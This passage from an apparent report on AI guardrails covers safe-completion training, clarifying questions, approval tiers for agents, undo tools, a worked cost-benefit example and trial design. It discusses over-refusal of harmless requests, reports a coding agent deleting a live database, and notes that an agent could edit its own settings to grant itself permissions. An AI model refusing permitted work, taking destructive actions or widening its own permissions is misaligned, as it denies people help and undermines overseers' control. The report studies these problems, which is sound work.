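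There is no comparable figure for young people. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. Some apps now let users contact a crisis line from within the chat, but the companies keep the data on how many do. The annual reports that California will require from 2027 will count referrals but not calls. No one has established whether a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counsellor, leads more people to accept help.

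## Choosing and testing a guardrail message

A crisis referral protects people only if they contact the service, and other guardrails depend on people's responses too. When a request or an action may be risky, a developer has at least seven options:

| Option | What people have to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Drop the plan or choose a safer one | They reword the request or ask another chatbot |
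| Answer safely in part | Use the general information and realize that something is missing | They think the answer is complete |
| Ask a clarifying question | Answer honestly | They leave, take offence or lie |
| Warn | Notice, believe and heed the warning | They no longer read such warnings |
| Require approval | Read the request and reject a bad one | They approve without reading |
| Make the action reversible | Notice a mistake in time and undo it | They find it too late |
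| Change the model so that no message is needed | Nothing at the time, but report problems later | They cannot tell what the model did |

Changing the model makes most sense where messages have achieved little. Labels on a flattering chatbot did not measurably change what users thought about their conflicts, so training the chatbot to flatter less seems more promising. Anthropic's auto mode applies a similar idea to approval prompts by trying to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. But people can't object to a restriction they don't know about, so a developer who removes the message should still publish the rule.

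### Safe-completion training

In August 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to give the safe part of an answer. Its earlier training had taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the earlier training failed. OpenAI's model o3 answered a prompt that asked, in neutral technical language, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework material from a distance, but it refused a prompt that asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious language.

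Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model learns to answer harmless questions fully, to give general guidance on sensitive ones, and to refuse the rest with a short reason and an alternative. If the user states a clear intent to harm, it should refuse even general information. During reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a score for each reply, the reward is

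*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. With invented scores, a detailed and dangerous answer (*h* = 1, *s* = 0) earns nothing, a bare refusal (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1) earns 0.1, and a useful general answer (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1) earns 0.6. The formula doesn't make safety absolute, however. A more detailed answer with a minor violation (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0.7) would earn 0.63, slightly more than the safe one.

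The helpfulness score also rewards open, well-reasoned refusals, so safe completion does not require the concealment that made partial compliance questionable in the rating experiments. In the firework example, GPT-5 openly declined to give detailed instructions, then named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. Three to five outside reviewers compared the two replies to each of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of replies safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest. When GPT-5 was compared with o3, reviewers judged 90% of GPT-5's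 replies and 85% of o3's safe, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%, but those models also differed in many other ways.

The reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy, so their ratings are a partly independent check on it. But they were reading other people's prompts, so their ratings do not show whether the people who wrote those prompts would have felt judged, reworded the request or gone elsewhere. OpenAI's automated ratings are less informative about helpfulness, because the scoring guide required the lowest score for a bare refusal. A model that added safety advice to its refusals would score higher even if no user wanted the advice.

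### Later tests of safe completion

General answers can be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. For ambiguous prompts, an AI grader judged 58% of general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It judged only 19% unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. For example, a chatbot asked how burglars defeat a lock could explain how to choose a better one.

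Models may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest prompts, so these figures do not prove that recasting the task makes a reply safer. The grader was also unreliable on ambiguous prompts. Its harm scores differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while each person's scores differed from other people's by an average of 0.56. Still, a developer should not assume that leaving out the steps makes an answer harmless.

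Uppaal and colleagues also tried five wordings of each ambiguous prompt. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of prompts and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, whether the reply was safe depended on the wording. Users who discover this have a good reason to keep rewording their prompts, which a refusal is supposed to prevent.

Researchers have since tried other ways to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change when a chatbot refuses, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. *POLAR* (2026), discussed below, concerns agents.

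OpenAI now uses safe completion to evaluate its models as well as to train them. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main measure for difficult prompts is the share of replies and actions that its policies allow. A curt refusal would count as allowed, so this measure does not show whether users received anything useful. OpenAI measures helpfulness on legitimate requests separately, and reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental caveats than earlier models.

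### Asking what the user means

A chatbot could also ask about an ambiguous request before it decides. The people in distress whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted this. In *Useless but Safe?*, an April 2026 benchmark, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues measured how much an explanation can help. They took 398 requests that looked harmful, gave each a benign purpose, and ran 5,970 conversations with 14 models. An AI model wrote the simulated users' follow-up messages according to fixed patterns.

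For each request, the researchers listed the harmless information that such a user would need. The models' first replies supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of it, depending on the model. When the user went on to explain their purpose, the share rose to between 37% and 75%. It rose much less when the user only complained, repeated the request or made small talk, so the explanation mattered, not just the extra messages.

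Explanations also led to more harmful replies. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% by the end with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65% with Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of the increase occurs because longer conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake, but the gap between the models suggests that developers can recover much of the usefulness with a fairly small loss of safety.

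Replies were also more useful than average after users explained the purpose of their request, and less useful after users argued that the chatbot was being too cautious. An angry user may therefore get less help than a calm one with the same need. The chatbot could ask about the purpose before the user gets angry.

The benchmark did not test such questions, because the simulated users volunteered their explanations. They also never left, took offence or lied. A fraudster can claim to be taking a marketing course as easily as a student can. Clarification is therefore most useful when the answer changes what help the person needs, and least useful when the chatbot would have to rely on a claim it can't verify before giving dangerous details.

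For agents, *DelegationBench* (2026) separates asking for a missing fact ("Which of the two files?") from asking for permission ("May I delete this file?"). A person can answer the factual question without considering the risk, so the answer should not count as approval. People might also disagree with agents' designers more about permission than about facts. Three computer science students labelled the benchmark's 156 scenarios. The majority thought the agent should act in 69 and ask for approval in 71, so developers have no obvious default.

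### Approval prompts for the riskiest actions

Developers can reduce approval fatigue by asking only about actions that could do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers:

1. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions, such as reading files, and keeps a log.
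2. It announces medium-risk actions and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel them.
3. It stops and waits for approval before irreversible, expensive or otherwise high-risk actions.

The middle tier depends on someone watching the screen, so it offers little protection for an agent that works overnight.

Where an agent acts can matter as much as what it does. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security* attributes to settings that let the agent change live systems during development work. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets agents freely edit files in the user's project folders but requires approval for changes elsewhere in the home directory. Otherwise, an agent could edit its own settings and give itself more permissions.

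Developers seem to want something similar. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

It is less clear that users should set the tiers themselves. In Yan's experiment, writing rules did not make people stricter, and this was already true before Yan added more participants. Among the first 94, those who wrote rules stopped 25 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who decided on each action, although only 16 of the 94 wrote rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that an agent could also learn the tiers from what a user usually approves, but this would treat careless approvals as preferences.

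When a prompt is necessary, it should explain the consequence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use the example of an agent that may send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent asks to send a file to the auditor, which looks fine unless the user knows that the file contains the full invoices. The researchers compared four kinds of prompt, with 20 volunteers for each:

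| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

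More information seems to have helped, but it is uncertain whether organizing it helped further. After adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 points lower with the consequence summary than with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, far more than most users would see. If 1% were harmful and approval rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the consequence summary would stop about 31 more harmful actions per 10,000 requests but also block about 580 more legitimate ones. Each decision would also take about twice as long. The consequence summary may be worthwhile for payments or deletions, but not for every file an agent opens.

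### Undoing mistakes

Reversible actions need fewer prompts because people can correct mistakes afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory, which software can always restore, from its effects on the outside world, which software can reverse only sometimes. Reading a file changes nothing, and restoring a saved copy can undo an edit, but a second email asking the recipient to ignore the first does not make them forget it.

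Saving files alone may not be enough, because the agent may still act on mistaken conclusions. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's memory and its working environment to an earlier point and keeps a record of what went wrong. *POLAR* gives each action a reversibility score and works out the recovery steps in advance so the user can inspect them before approving.

Such tools are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo outside effects such as payments. People also have to notice a mistake while it can still be undone, so developers should test how long users take to find errors before choosing how long to keep backups. An "undo" button might also make people check less carefully, although none of these works measured that.

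### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 people ask a chatbot to plan a long fast. Of these, 100 have a medical condition that makes fasting dangerous and would be harmed if they got an ordinary answer. The other 9,900 would be fine.

A warning lists the conditions that make fasting dangerous, but it also puts off 200 people who would have been fine. A partial answer gives general information without a daily plan. It prevents 50 harms but fails to help 2,500 people who would have been fine. A refusal turns away everyone but prevents only 80 harms, because 20 of the people at risk find a plan elsewhere.

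To compare the options, the company has to decide how many harmless users it would turn away to prevent one harm. Suppose it chooses 200. Each option's score is then 200 times the number of harms prevented, minus the number of harmless users turned away:

| Option | Harms prevented | Harmless users turned away | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning, heeded by 40% of those at risk | 40 | 200 | 7,800 |
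| Warning, heeded by 5% of those at risk | 5 | 200 | 800 |
| Partial answer | 50 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Refusal | 80 | 9,900 | 6,100 |

The warning is the best option only if at least 38.5% of the people at risk heed it. At 40%, it is best by a small margin. If only 5% heed it, the partial answer is much better, and even refusal is better than the warning. A company that measured 40% in a single session could choose the wrong message if regular users soon stopped reading the warning.

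The choice also depends on how much the company values preventing a harm. If it would turn away 500 harmless users to prevent one harm, refusal scores best whether people heed the warning 40% or 5% of the time. Measuring behaviour more accurately cannot settle how many harmless users the company should be willing to turn away.

### A test protocol

A test of a guardrail message should measure the quantities in that table under conditions close to normal use:

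1. Randomly assign people to see the message from the start, to see it for the first time near the end, or never to see it. These are the three histories that Wang and Baiocchi's definition of habituation compares.
2. Choose a behavioural outcome before collecting data, such as whether people reject a dangerous command or check a wrong answer. Also ask about anger, trust and satisfaction, but do not use them as substitutes.
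3. Continue for several weeks, and record how often each person sees the message.
4. Include harmless and harmful requests, and keep the harmful ones rare. Report mistakes on both.
5. Recruit enough people from groups that the message could affect differently, such as teenagers, people in distress or people who depend on a companion chatbot. Analyse their results separately and interview some of them.

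Researchers cannot always include a control group that sees no message. Withholding crisis information from suicidal people would be unethical, so researchers should compare a new referral with the usual one. They can test messages about dangerous commands in an environment where the commands do no damage. They should also agree in advance when to stop the trial if a message seems to be hurting people.

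Tests of the model cannot replace tests with vulnerable users. OpenAI introduced evaluations for users under 18 in August 2026, and its Astra system card covers six areas, including self-harm and emotional reliance. These evaluations check whether the model's replies meet the company's standards for teenagers, but they don't measure how teenagers respond.

### How many people a test needs

The size of a trial depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of *d* = 0.15 between two groups' averages. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people in each group is then

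*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 2 × 7.85 / 0.0225 ≈ 700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people. The protocol's three groups would need about 2,100 people in total, or about 2,800 recruits if a quarter dropped out.

By the same formula, an experiment with 20 people per group, like the one by Hossain and colleagues, can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.89 or larger when each person contributes one average score. That explains why a potentially useful difference between two of their prompts remained uncertain.

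Trials with yes-or-no outcomes can need more people. To distinguish a message that 40% of people heed from one that 35% heed, researchers need about 1,470 people per group. Vulnerable people need a sample of their own. If they make up 5% of users, a trial with 700 people per group would include only about 35 of them in each. To detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between a message's effect on vulnerable users and its effect on other users, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups: vulnerable users with and without the message, and other users with and without it.

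### When to overrule user satisfaction

User dissatisfaction matters, and when it follows an over-refusal, it usually suggests that the developer should change the guardrail. The case for keeping a guardrail despite dissatisfaction is strongest when someone else would bear the harm. For example, a person who wants to get into a partner's email account cannot consent on the partner's behalf, however annoying the refusal is.

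Satisfaction is also a poor guide when people lack the information to judge a reply, as when participants rated false answers above refusals. Developers should give little weight to a preference that would probably disappear if people learned the truth. They should also give little weight to a first reaction that people later reverse, like that of the man who was furious about a referral but eventually agreed with it. Developers cannot assume that everyone will change their mind, so they should ask people again after a few days.

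Overruling an adult is harder to justify when they understand the risk and would be the only one harmed. A warning or a delay usually respects their choice better than a refusal. Someone in an acute crisis may be an exception, because their wishes can change quickly and the harm may be permanent.

### Who should decide

Companies currently make most of these decisions. OpenAI's safe-completion policy prohibits "meaningful facilitation", meaning help that would make a harmful act materially easier, and OpenAI also judges whether its models' replies break that rule. Companies know their products best, but they benefit from satisfying users and avoiding blame, and neither interest necessarily matches the public's.

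Who should be involved depends on the decision. When only their own files are at stake, users can reasonably choose how often an agent interrupts them. An employer should have a say when the agent can reach customers' data. Clinicians and people who have lived through a crisis should help write referrals, since each group knows things the other does not. For risks to the public, legislators or regulators are better placed than a company to set a minimum standard, because the people a refusal protects are often not the company's customers.

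Companies could make their choices easier to challenge by publishing the value they place on preventing a harm, the number of harmless users they expect to turn away and the results of their trials. They should also let people appeal, especially when a guardrail depends on who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can apply stricter limits to users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Someone flagged by mistake could be repeatedly refused help that the same model would give others, and could not correct the mistake without knowing about the flag.
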